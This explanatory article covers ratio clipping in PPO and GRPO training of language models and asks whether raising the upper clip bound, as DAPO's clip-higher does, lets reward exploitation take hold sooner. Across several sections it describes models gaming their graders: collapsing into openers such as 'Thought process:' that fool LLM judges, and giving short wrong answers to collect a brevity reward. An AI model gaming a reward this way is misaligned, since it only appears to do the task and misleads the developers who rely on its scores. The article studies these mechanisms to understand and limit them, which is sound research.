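# Asymmetric and relaxed ratio clipping in language-model reinforcement learning, and its effect on reward exploitation

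## How does reinforcement learning update a language model, and what can its reward get wrong?

Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some reinforcement learning algorithms use ratio clipping to limit how far a batch of scored text can change the probability of any one word in it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of these, PPO, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that is designed for language models and needs fewer computing resources.

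Since 2025 many training recipes have loosened the clip on probability increases, mostly to keep the model from settling too early on one way of answering. This clip also limits how much one wrongly scored response can change the model, so loosening it might let the model learn a grader's mistakes sooner.

### The policy and its entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This distribution over the next token is the policy. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

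$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. One token at 0.99 and another at 0.01 give 0.06, and a certain outcome gives zero. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, an open-source training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treat entropy as one of the main dials to watch during a run. When it falls very low the model has stopped trying alternatives; when it climbs very high the output tends towards gibberish and repetition. Researchers call a rapid fall entropy collapse, and it was the usual reason for loosening the clip.

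### One training round

PPO and GRPO both work in rounds. For a language model, a round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts and sets aside a frozen copy of the current model, the old policy.
2. The old policy writes responses to each prompt. Together these make up the rollout batch.
3. A grader gives each response a score, the reward. The grader may be a fixed rule, a model trained on human preferences, or another language model with instructions to mark answers.
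4. The program converts rewards into advantages. An advantage states how much better or worse a response scored than expected.
5. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the batch. Then the program discards the batch, copies the updated model and samples again.

A gradient step raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *DAPO* uses batches of 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. The optimiser processes 512 responses per update, so it makes 16 updates before the model generates new responses. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one to four updates per batch as common practice, so *DAPO* makes many more than usual.

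Reusing a batch saves expensive text generation, but it creates a mismatch. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the responses. The probability ratio keeps track of the gap, token by token:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

Here π_θ is the current policy and π_old is the older policy that generated the samples. At the first update the two are the same, so *r* equals 1. If later updates raise a token's probability from 0.010 to 0.015, its ratio is 1.5. The algorithms multiply each advantage by this ratio to correct for the samples coming from a slightly outdated model.

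The correction alone does not keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of their method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the ratio, the average score was −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. The average was 0.82 when they used a clip that removed the incentive to push *r* outside the range 0.8 to 1.2.

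If the optimiser makes only one update per batch, *r* is still 1 when it computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* defines GRPO with a clip, but its training run made only one update per batch. The clip can affect training when the optimiser reuses samples, or when the copy of the model that generates text lags behind the copy being trained, as happens in large asynchronous systems. A comparison of two clip settings is therefore hard to interpret without the number of updates per batch.

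### From scores to advantages

PPO and GRPO differ mainly in where the expected score comes from. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict it at every token. For language models that network is usually about as large as the policy itself, which costs a lot of memory, and it has a hard job, since the grader typically gives one score at the very end. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

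$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{\sigma}$$

*R_i* is the reward of response *i*, *m* is the mean reward of the *G* responses in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. When the grader gives one score per response, every token in that response receives the same advantage.

In a group of 16 responses where one earns a reward of 1 and the other fifteen earn 0, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.0625/0.242, about −0.26. For pass-or-fail rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share *p* of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). Some software divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G* to compute the standard deviation, a convention that *SPPO* (2026) writes out, which gives +3.75 and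 −0.25 in this example. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does, leaves the advantages unchanged because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how rare success is. The last two columns show Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division.

| Successes out of 16 | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Success, Dr. GRPO | Failure, Dr. GRPO |
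|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

If all sixteen responses succeed or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every response fails or nearly every response succeeds. Dropping the division removes that bias, but it also weakens the signal from hard problems that only one attempt in sixteen solves, and the model may have the most to learn from those. An unreliable grader changes this trade-off, because the formula uses only the scores and gives a lone false success the same +3.87 advantage as a lone true one.

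### What a reward can get wrong

A superficial reward feature is a property of a response that raises its score without making it better at the intended task. Reward exploitation, more often called reward hacking, is the increasing use of such features during training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition from earlier work, in which a reward is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on it but lower on the true reward, which represents what the developers want.

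Suppose a grader marks mathematics answers against a reference solution, but wrongly gives full marks to any answer that opens with the phrase "Thought process:". Suppose also that, at the start of training, the model gives the first token of that phrase a probability of 0.01 and almost always completes the phrase after producing that token. In a group of 16 responses, the chance that at least one opens this way is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. A batch the size of *DAPO*'s, with 512 prompts, would contain roughly 82 such responses spread over about 76 prompts, so the optimiser would have examples of the phrase from the first batch even though it is rare.

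The advantage the phrase receives depends on how many of the other fifteen attempts at the same problem succeed. If they all fail, the phrase gets +3.87. If eight solve the problem properly, nine of the sixteen attempts score full marks and the phrase gets only +0.88. The phrase therefore gains most on hard problems, where a developer would most like the reward to be trustworthy.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared answers with a reference solution and returned yes or no. The policy collapsed into writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its responses fell below 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then submitted "Thought process:" as a complete answer to several graders. On a mixed set of factual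 and commonsense questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted it 73% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 29%, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The weakness was also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers trained new graders on a dataset that included 20,000 openers marked as wrong, the acceptance rate fell to nearly zero.

GRPO's original objective gives the tokens in short exploits extra weight because it averages over the tokens within each response. At equal advantage, a token in a 30-token response carries about 33 times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. *DAPO* gives all tokens in the group equal weight. It therefore changes more than the clip, and some of the other changes could also affect exploitation.

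Other superficial features, such as length or a house format with a fixed set of headings, are common from the start. If ten of sixteen responses already use the headings and the grader rewards nothing else, those ten get an advantage of +0.77 each and the other six get −1.29. Training has less to change because most of the model's output already has the feature. A token's probability can rise by at most two-thirds from 0.6, but a hundredfold from 0.01. Length depends on every place where the response could have stopped, rather than on one particular token.

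Li and colleagues call length the best-documented case of exploitation in training from human feedback. In their own experiments, the developers wanted brevity as well as correctness, so they added a reward for short answers to the reward for correct ones. A small Qwen model trained only on correctness took 205 tokens to correctly find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, while the same model trained on the sum of both rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. A larger Qwen model trained on the sum gave at least one correct answer in four attempts on 22% of problems, compared with 58% when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers.

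Their explanation is that a short answer is easier to produce reliably than a right one. They prove, for a simplified model with three possible actions, that GRPO's average update eventually favours the easy reward from any starting point. In one worked example, the easy action starts at a probability of 0.05 and the honest one at 0.45. The honest action gains probability first and the true reward rises with it, so a run can look healthy for quite a while before the easy action takes over.

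The proof uses an objective without clipping. In that model, exploitation requires only that a superficial feature earn reward more reliably than the real task does. Clipping could still change how soon exploitation takes over.

Developers can also reduce the opportunity for reward hacking by choosing a stricter grader. Yu and colleagues avoided learned reward models because of their record of reward hacking, and instead used a rule that checks whether the final answer matches. To make the rule reliable, they rewrote their mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. This approach is limited to tasks with checkable answers, which many tasks lack.

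### Other limits on an update

Several other methods also restrain training, and their names are easy to confuse. Ratio clipping acts on individual tokens. Once a token's ratio has passed the bound in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole update when its size exceeds a threshold, but keeps its direction. Reward clipping caps the score before the program computes advantages. This would not fix the stock phrase problem, because an answer wrongly given full marks scores no higher than one that deserves them. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

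The reference model can stay fixed for the whole run, but the old policy changes every round. A ratio clip therefore slows the policy's drift within each round without limiting the total, so a feature that keeps earning reward can keep growing. *DeepSeekMath* presents the KL penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model. Yu and colleagues removed it because, they argued, a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many other reasoning recipes have also removed it. In those runs, the ratio clip is one of the few things left that slow the policy's drift.

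## How does the ratio clip limit what one high-reward sample can do?

PPO and GRPO train a model by raising an objective, a single number to which every sampled token contributes one term. Without a clip, the term is *rA*, the token's probability ratio times its advantage. For a token from a well-scored response, *rA* keeps growing as the token becomes more likely, so the optimiser always has a reason to push further. The clipped term stops growing at a set ratio:

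$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

The clip function returns *r* when *r* lies between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. Schulman and colleagues used the same ε for both bounds and suggested 0.2, which gives the bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 used in the examples below. On the robotics tasks, an ε of 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the common range for ε.

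### Where the gradient vanishes

The optimiser follows the slope of the objective, so a token influences training only if its term still changes when its probability changes. Where the term equals *rA*, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta (rA) = rA\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

When the term equals *r* times *A*, the token contributes a gradient proportional to *r* times *A*. When the term equals a bound times *A*, it is constant, so its gradient is zero. Which case applies depends on the sign of the advantage and whether the ratio is above or below the bounds. The table shows the four combinations for advantages of +1 and −1.

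| Advantage | Ratio | *rA* | Bound × *A* | Smaller value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero (upper clipping) |
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Active, raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero (lower clipping) |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Active, lowers the probability |

The clip removes a token's gradient when the token scored well and its probability ratio is already above the upper bound, or when it scored badly and its ratio is already below the lower bound. A well-scored token that has become less likely, or a badly scored one that has become more likely, keeps its gradient. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that a token keeps its gradient if *A*(*r* − 1) ≤ 0 or |*r* − 1| ≤ ε. With decoupled bounds, the second condition becomes 1 − ε_low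 ≤ *r* ≤ 1 + ε_high.

The method depends on the minimum in the formula, which makes the objective ignore gains beyond the bounds but count losses in full. If the objective used the clipped ratio alone, every token outside the bounds would lose its gradient, including those that had moved the wrong way, and the optimiser could not bring them back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested this version on simulated control tasks and found that it performed extremely badly.

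In GRPO, all sixteen responses to a prompt share one probability distribution for the first token because they begin from the same text. If only one response succeeds, it might start with the same token as two of the failures. While the ratio is near 1, the success pushes that token's probability up with a strength of 3.87 and the two failures push it down with 0.26 each, for a net push of about +3.4. If the ratio reaches 1.25, clipping removes the success's contribution, but the failures still push down with a combined strength of about 0.65, so another update on these responses would make the token less likely.

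If the grader always rewards an exploit, no penalty lowers the exploit's probability after its ratio passes the clip bound. For example, if every answer that opens with "Thought process:" gets full marks, no answer with that opening ever has a negative advantage.

### Dual clipping

The standard clip sets no limit on the term for a token with a negative advantage that has become much more likely, so a failure that should barely count can dominate an update. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.02, for a ratio of 20. If the token comes from one of fifteen failures in a group with one success, its advantage is −0.26 and its weight in the update has a magnitude of about 5.2. A token from the success has a weight of only 3.87 at a ratio of 1.

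The problem first became pressing in game playing. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for *Honor of Kings*, an online battle game, on a system with 600,000 processor cores. Samples arrived from many older versions of the policy, some of them far from the version in training, so very large ratios could occur. Their remedy, dual clipping, adds a floor to the term when the advantage is negative:

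$$\max\big(\min(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A),\ cA\big), \qquad c > 1$$

Ye and colleagues set *c* to 3, so a token with an advantage of −1 can contribute no less than −3, however large its ratio. Once the ratio exceeds 3, the term is constant and its gradient is zero. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that dual clipping is now a default in verl, an open-source framework for training language models.

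The floor removes the penalty from negative-advantage tokens whose probability has more than tripled, and some of those may be the tokens that most need correcting. The upper bound 1 + ε_high never removes the gradient of a negative-advantage token. Raising it therefore leaves penalties unchanged but lets positive-advantage tokens keep their gradient until their probability ratio reaches the higher bound.

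### A rare token and a large advantage

A token from the only success in a group of sixteen has an advantage of +3.87, so its initial gradient weight is nearly four times that of a token with an advantage of +1.00. Clipping removes the gradient for both tokens at the same ratio.

The next table follows a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 in a simplified model with a single next-token distribution. The optimiser reuses the same response at every update and takes plain gradient steps. Each step changes only the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, by 0.025 times the gradient. This step size is arbitrary, chosen to make the pattern visible. The token's probability at any point is 0.01 times the ratio in the table.

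| Updates on the batch | Ratio, *A* = +1.00 | Ratio, *A* = +3.87 | Ratio, *A* = +3.87, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 3.29 |

The token with the large advantage passes the bound after two updates and the other after seven. Both then stop rising, at probabilities of 0.0122 and 0.0120. In this setting, the lone success's larger advantage gets its token to the bound sooner but adds almost nothing to the probability it reaches. Without a clip, that token would have reached 0.033 after eight updates, and its growth would still be accelerating because the gradient increases with the ratio.

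The example assumes that the optimiser uses the same response repeatedly, as the original PPO did by making several passes over each batch. Many language-model recipes, including *DAPO*, make only one pass. *DAPO* divides each batch among its updates, so each response enters a single update. The response can change its tokens' probabilities only in that update, at whatever ratio the earlier updates have left, and the clip has no later updates from the same response to block.

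In a one-pass recipe, the clip mostly limits features that many responses share. The stock phrase from the earlier example would appear in roughly five responses per *DAPO* update. These responses answer different prompts but train the same weights, so making the phrase more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after others. By the later updates, the phrase may already have passed a ratio of 1.2 in some of the remaining responses, and its first token then contributes nothing there. If a false success has nothing in common with the rest of the batch, the clip does not weaken the single update it contributes to.

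### How a token can still pass the bound

The ratio can still go past the 1.2 limit in the table. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), another textbook, describes the clip as "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". A trust region is a limit on how far the policy may move in one round. The clip changes what the optimiser gains from moving a token further, but it does not act on the probability itself, which can keep moving in several ways.

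The clip has no effect on the first update on a new batch, because every ratio is still 1. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noted in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, the optimiser takes the same step it would take without the clip. The size of that step depends on the learning rate, the gradient and the optimiser's other settings. The first update can include a large share of the batch. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on batches of 1,024 responses, divided into four updates of 256, so the clip could not affect a quarter of the responses in each batch.

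With large steps, a large advantage can move a token further as well as faster, because the clip removes the gradient only after the ratio has crossed a bound, and a single update can carry it well past that bound. If the step size in the simplified model were four times larger, the first update would raise the probability of the token with an advantage of +3.87 from 0.01 to 0.0146, a ratio of 1.46. The token with an advantage of +1.00 would reach a ratio of only 1.10.

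After an overshoot, the clipped term is flat. It neither pushes the token further nor pulls it back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this lack of corrective gradients as the reason why ratio clipping fails to keep the policy close to its predecessor. Wang and colleagues proposed a correction they called rollback, which reverses the slope outside the bounds. For a positive advantage, the ratio in the clipped term becomes

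$$-\alpha r + (1+\alpha)(1+\varepsilon) \quad \text{when } r \ge 1+\varepsilon$$

so the term now shrinks as *r* grows, and the optimiser has a reason to bring the token back. The constant α sets how strong that reason is. Even so, their proof that every ratio stays within the bounds holds only in the limit where α becomes infinitely large.

#### Pushes from other tokens

A token's probability can keep rising after its own gradient has vanished, because the probabilities at one position must add up to 1. Suppose a common opening word has a probability of 0.90, "Thought process:" starts at 0.01, and all fifteen failures in a group open with the common word. If training lowers the common word's probability to 0.85, its ratio is 0.94, well inside the bounds. The other openings now share 0.15 instead of 0.10. If they keep their relative sizes, each rises by half, and "Thought process:" goes from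 0.010 to 0.015. Its ratio is then 1.5, even though no response containing it contributed to the increase.

Shared weights have a similar effect across positions and prompts. Wang and colleagues proved a general version of the result. A token whose gradient the clip has already zeroed still moves further past the bound if the whole batch's gradient step points even partly in the direction that pushes the token outward, provided the step is small enough. They checked one million samples from their benchmark tasks and found that the directional condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

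Momentum can also carry a token's ratio further past the bound. Adam, the usual optimiser, steps along a running average of recent gradients. At the standard setting, a new gradient enters the average with a weight of 0.1, and that weight shrinks by a tenth at every later update, so most of the gradient's influence comes in later updates. When a token crosses the bound, the clip cancels its new gradients but leaves the old ones in the average. The average also carries over from one batch to the next, so gradients from a discarded batch can still move the model.

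#### What earlier experiments found

Researchers measured ratios above the clip's upper bound in simulated robots and other control tasks years before ratio clipping became standard for language models. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks, even though the upper bound was 1.2. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid and recorded the largest ratio every 25 steps. It was consistently above the bound, both in the standard implementation of PPO and in a version with only the core algorithm.

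The average change in the policy was much smaller. In the same humanoid runs, the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the limit of 0.07 that Engstrom and colleagues used for TRPO, an older method that constrains this divergence directly. The probabilities of a few actions can therefore change far more than the clipping bound suggests, even when the average change is small. These large changes matter for reward exploitation because an exploit may depend on a single token at the start of a response.

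The two groups disagree about how much the clip matters. Engstrom and colleagues found that the two versions of PPO drifted in different patterns despite using the same clip. The versions differed in details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate, which the group concluded explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Wang and colleagues agreed that the clip cannot strictly confine the policy, but still considered it essential for restraining the policy and keeping training stable. The −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues recorded without a clip supports the second view, at least for the settings they used.

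These numbers don't carry over directly to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens and usually train with fewer passes over each batch. But the experiments show that with a ratio bound of 1.2, the ratio can still reach several times that value.

#### A new bound for every batch

Even when no token overshoots, the limit applies only within one rollout batch, because each batch resets the old policy. A token whose probability rose from 0.010 to 0.012 in one batch can rise to 0.0144 in the next.

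The bound also applies to each token separately, while the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If five uncertain tokens in a row each become 20% more likely, which puts each ratio at the bound, the sequence becomes about 2.5 times as likely. "Thought process:" gains less because only its first token is uncertain, and the probabilities of the later ones have little room to rise.

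### How often clipping takes effect

In most language-model runs, the clip removes very few gradients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give an empirical rule of thumb that ordinary GRPO training usually clips less than 1% of tokens. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clipped fraction never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token response.

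Two aspects of those runs kept the number low. Chen and colleagues assigned rewards by coin flip to study what clipping does when the reward carries no information. If one response raises a phrase's probability, another is as likely to lower it as to raise it, so ratios are less likely to drift in one direction. A consistent reward, whether right or wrong, would push the same features the same way throughout the batch and should produce more clipping. The learning rate was also only 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate Qi and colleagues used, and smaller steps keep ratios closer to 1.

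The clip can affect the tokens that matter even when the clip fraction is low. The fraction counts every token in a response, and many of them could never reach the upper bound. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token that starts above 0.833 can never reach a ratio of 1.2. The second half of a familiar word or a bracket that closes a formula often falls into this group. An uncertain opening token that determines which approach a response takes is only one token among thousands, so the clip could affect it every time and hardly change the overall fraction.

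The clip fraction also doesn't measure how far ratios go past the bound. A token at a ratio of 1.21 counts the same as one at 4. To learn whether the bound is holding, a developer would also need to record the largest ratios, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and preferably count upper and lower clipping separately.

Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, with the ratio clip switched off. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. This was a single failure, and other models in the same study trained without a clip and did not collapse.

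As a deliberately easy test, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should bring the reward close to 100%. With ordinary PPO clipping, the reward rose at first and then collapsed. Training became stable when they limited the change in each token's probability instead of the probability ratio. Clipping therefore doesn't always keep a longer run stable, although a short run can sometimes do without it.

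#### Updates per batch

The number of updates per batch largely determines how much clipping is possible. With four updates, each on responses not yet used for training, the clip fraction is zero in the first update and can grow in the next three as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses. *DAPO*'s 16 updates allow more drift. Making several passes over the batch increases clipping further, because from the second pass on, training on each response has already changed the probabilities of its tokens.

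A single average over the batch hides this pattern. Suppose the clip removes no gradients in the first of four equal updates, 0.1% in the second, 0.2% in the third and 0.5% in the fourth. The reported average would be 0.2%, less than half the fraction in the last update. Comparing two recipes by their clip fractions makes sense only if they use similar numbers of updates and similar learning rates.

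#### Stale samples

In asynchronous systems, some machines generate text while others train, so by the time a response reaches the optimiser, the model may be several updates ahead of the copy that wrote it. If the program measures the ratio against the policy that wrote it, the clip can take effect at the first update that uses the response. Suppose the phrase had a probability of 0.010 when the model wrote a response, and training on other responses has since raised it to 0.013. The ratio is already 1.3, so if the response has a positive advantage, the phrase's first token contributes nothing to the update. Staleness strengthens the protection here because the bound also applies to growth that occurred while the response was waiting.

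Staleness can also loosen the limit. If the token's probability had fallen to 0.007 in the meantime, its ratio would be 0.7, and a positive advantage could push it up until the ratio reached 1.2. The probability would then be 0.012, a rise of 71% from its current value rather than 20%. A negative advantage on a token that has become much more likely produces the oversized penalties that dual clipping was designed to limit.

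#### Mismatched software

Ratios can differ from 1 even when the model that generates text and the model being trained have the same weights. Developers usually generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs may round numbers differently or do the same arithmetic in a different order, and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the token is rare, even a small difference in probability can change the ratio substantially.

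If the denominator of the ratio is the probability that the sampling software recorded, the mismatch enters the ratio directly. For example, if the sampling software recorded 0.0100 and the training software computes 0.0125, the ratio is 1.25 before any learning has taken place. That is already above the upper bound of 1.2, so a positive-advantage token loses its gradient. If the two values are reversed, the ratio starts at 0.8, and the token's probability can rise by half before the ratio reaches the upper bound.

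Alternatively, the program can run every response through the training software once before the first update and use the resulting probabilities as the denominator. All ratios then start at 1, and the bounds work as intended. However, the responses still came from the sampling software's slightly different distribution, and the ratios no longer correct for that mismatch.

Developers can check the clip fraction at the first update of each batch. It should be zero if the samples are fresh and the training software has recomputed the old probabilities. If the program uses the sampler's probabilities instead and the fraction is above zero, stale samples or mismatched software have used part of the range between the bounds before training on the batch begins.

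## Why was the upper bound raised on its own?

In *DAPO*, published in March 2025, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with plain GRPO. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 questions across two papers, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. Entropy fell quickly during training, and the sampled responses to some prompts became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare.

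Yu and colleagues blamed the upper bound. They raised ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 and left ε_low at 0.2, a change they called clip-higher.

### The argument about rare tokens

Yu and colleagues compared two tokens at the usual ε of 0.2. One starts a batch at a probability of 0.01 and can rise to 0.012 before the clip removes its gradient. The other starts at 0.9 and effectively has no cap, because its limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. They called unlikely tokens "exploration" tokens and likely ones "exploitation" tokens. Exploitation here means relying on what already works, not exploiting a flawed reward.

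| Probability under the old policy | Cap at ε_high = 0.2 | Cap at ε_high = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | None |
| 0.90 | None | None |

Clip-higher adds only 0.0008 to the rare token's cap, but the gains compound from batch to batch. A token that ended each batch exactly at its cap would take 22 batches to climb from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 with a bound of 1.2, and 16 with a bound of 1.28.

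The example overstates how freely the common token can move. In the simplified model used earlier, where an update changes only the sampled token's logit, one update with an advantage of +1 adds about 0.0002 to either token's probability. That is 2.5% of the rare token's probability but only 0.025% of the common one's, so the clip stops only the rare token.

Yu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the tokens clipped by the upper bound to check that it acts on unlikely tokens. The mean was below 0.2. This follows partly from the arithmetic, since the most likely tokens can never reach the bound and rare tokens' ratios change faster. The measurement confirms that the bound acts on unlikely tokens, but it doesn't show whether those tokens are useful new ideas or mistakes.

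*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of common reinforcement learning techniques, found that an upper bound of 1.2 mostly clipped connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step of reasoning. With a bound of 1.28, clipping became much less frequent and shifted towards words such as "is" and "the". This supports the idea that the tighter bound restricts how the model continues an argument.

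*BandPO* (2026), which proposes bounds that depend on a token's probability, reports more mixed evidence. In its runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, clip-higher roughly halved the total amount of clipping, but upper clipping of tokens with probability below 0.2 made up about 20% of all clipping with either setting. With the standard bounds, that share rose as high as 60% in the first 50 steps, while entropy was collapsing. The timing fits the explanation in *DAPO*, but it does not prove that the clipping caused the collapse.

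The more direct evidence in *DAPO* is that raising the upper bound (clip-higher) kept entropy higher and made the model's responses more varied. In later runs, Yu and colleagues found that a slow rise in entropy was associated with better performance.

Entropy is a useful warning sign, but higher entropy does not always mean better answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their final scores did not follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The best score at that size was 77.2%, from the *DAPO* recipe.

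### Why the lower bound stayed at 0.2

A larger ε_low would let training reduce a badly scored token's probability further within each batch. Yu and colleagues expected this to drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero and shrink the range of responses the model could sample.

Suppose responses usually open with one of a few common words, and a rare opening word has a probability of 0.01. If that probability fell to the lower bound in each of ten consecutive batches, it would end at about 0.0011 with ε_low at 0.2, and about 0.0004 with ε_low at 0.28. In a batch of 8,192 responses, the word would then appear about nine times in the first case and three times in the second. A token that stops appearing in the samples can no longer receive a positive advantage, so only updates from other tokens or prompts can bring it back.

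The token may also have done nothing wrong. A promising first step shares the penalty when the model follows it with an arithmetic error.

This was a prediction, and *DAPO* reports no run with a larger ε_low. Later work, including *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), tested changes to each bound separately.

### How much of the improvement came from clip-higher?

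Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and reported the AIME 2024 score after each, averaged over 32 attempts at the competition.

| Change added | Gain (points) | Score after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 6 | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 2 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 3 | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 1 | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling, completing *DAPO* | 8 | 50 |

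Overlong filtering excludes responses that the length limit cut off. Soft overlong punishment lowers the reward gradually as a response grows from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. Token-level loss gives every token in the group equal weight. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts on which all 16 responses succeeded or all 16 failed. The ratio clip could take effect in 15 of the 16 updates per rollout batch, so a change in the bound could affect most updates.

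Clip-higher added two points to a recipe that already had overlong filtering. The table doesn't show how much it would have added to plain GRPO, or how much the full recipe would lose without it. If Yu and colleagues had added the changes in a different order, the gain measured for each one could have been different, even with the same final score. For example, the eight points from dynamic sampling may depend partly on clip-higher, because more varied responses make it easier to find prompts with both successes and failures.

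Two points is also a small difference on this competition, equal to 0.6 of a question. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the effect of chance in answering the questions, but not in training the model.

Two of these gains were different in a later reproduction. verl's *Recipe* (2025) for *DAPO* lists 52% for the full method, 50% without dynamic sampling and 44% without dynamic sampling or token-level loss. Dynamic sampling therefore added two points instead of eight, and token-level loss added six instead of one, although the 44% run also used different hardware and a different software version. Both differences are larger than the two points credited to clip-higher, which every listed run included. According to the same page, most of the original experiments, including the best one, left out overlong filtering, so the rows of the original table may not be strictly cumulative.

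*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance Seed, instead removed one change at a time from a finished recipe. It used PPO with a value model, but the same starting model, bounds and 16 updates per batch. The full recipe scored 60% on AIME 2024, and removing clip-higher lowered the score to 46%. Three repeats of the full recipe peaked at 60% to 61%, so the 14-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

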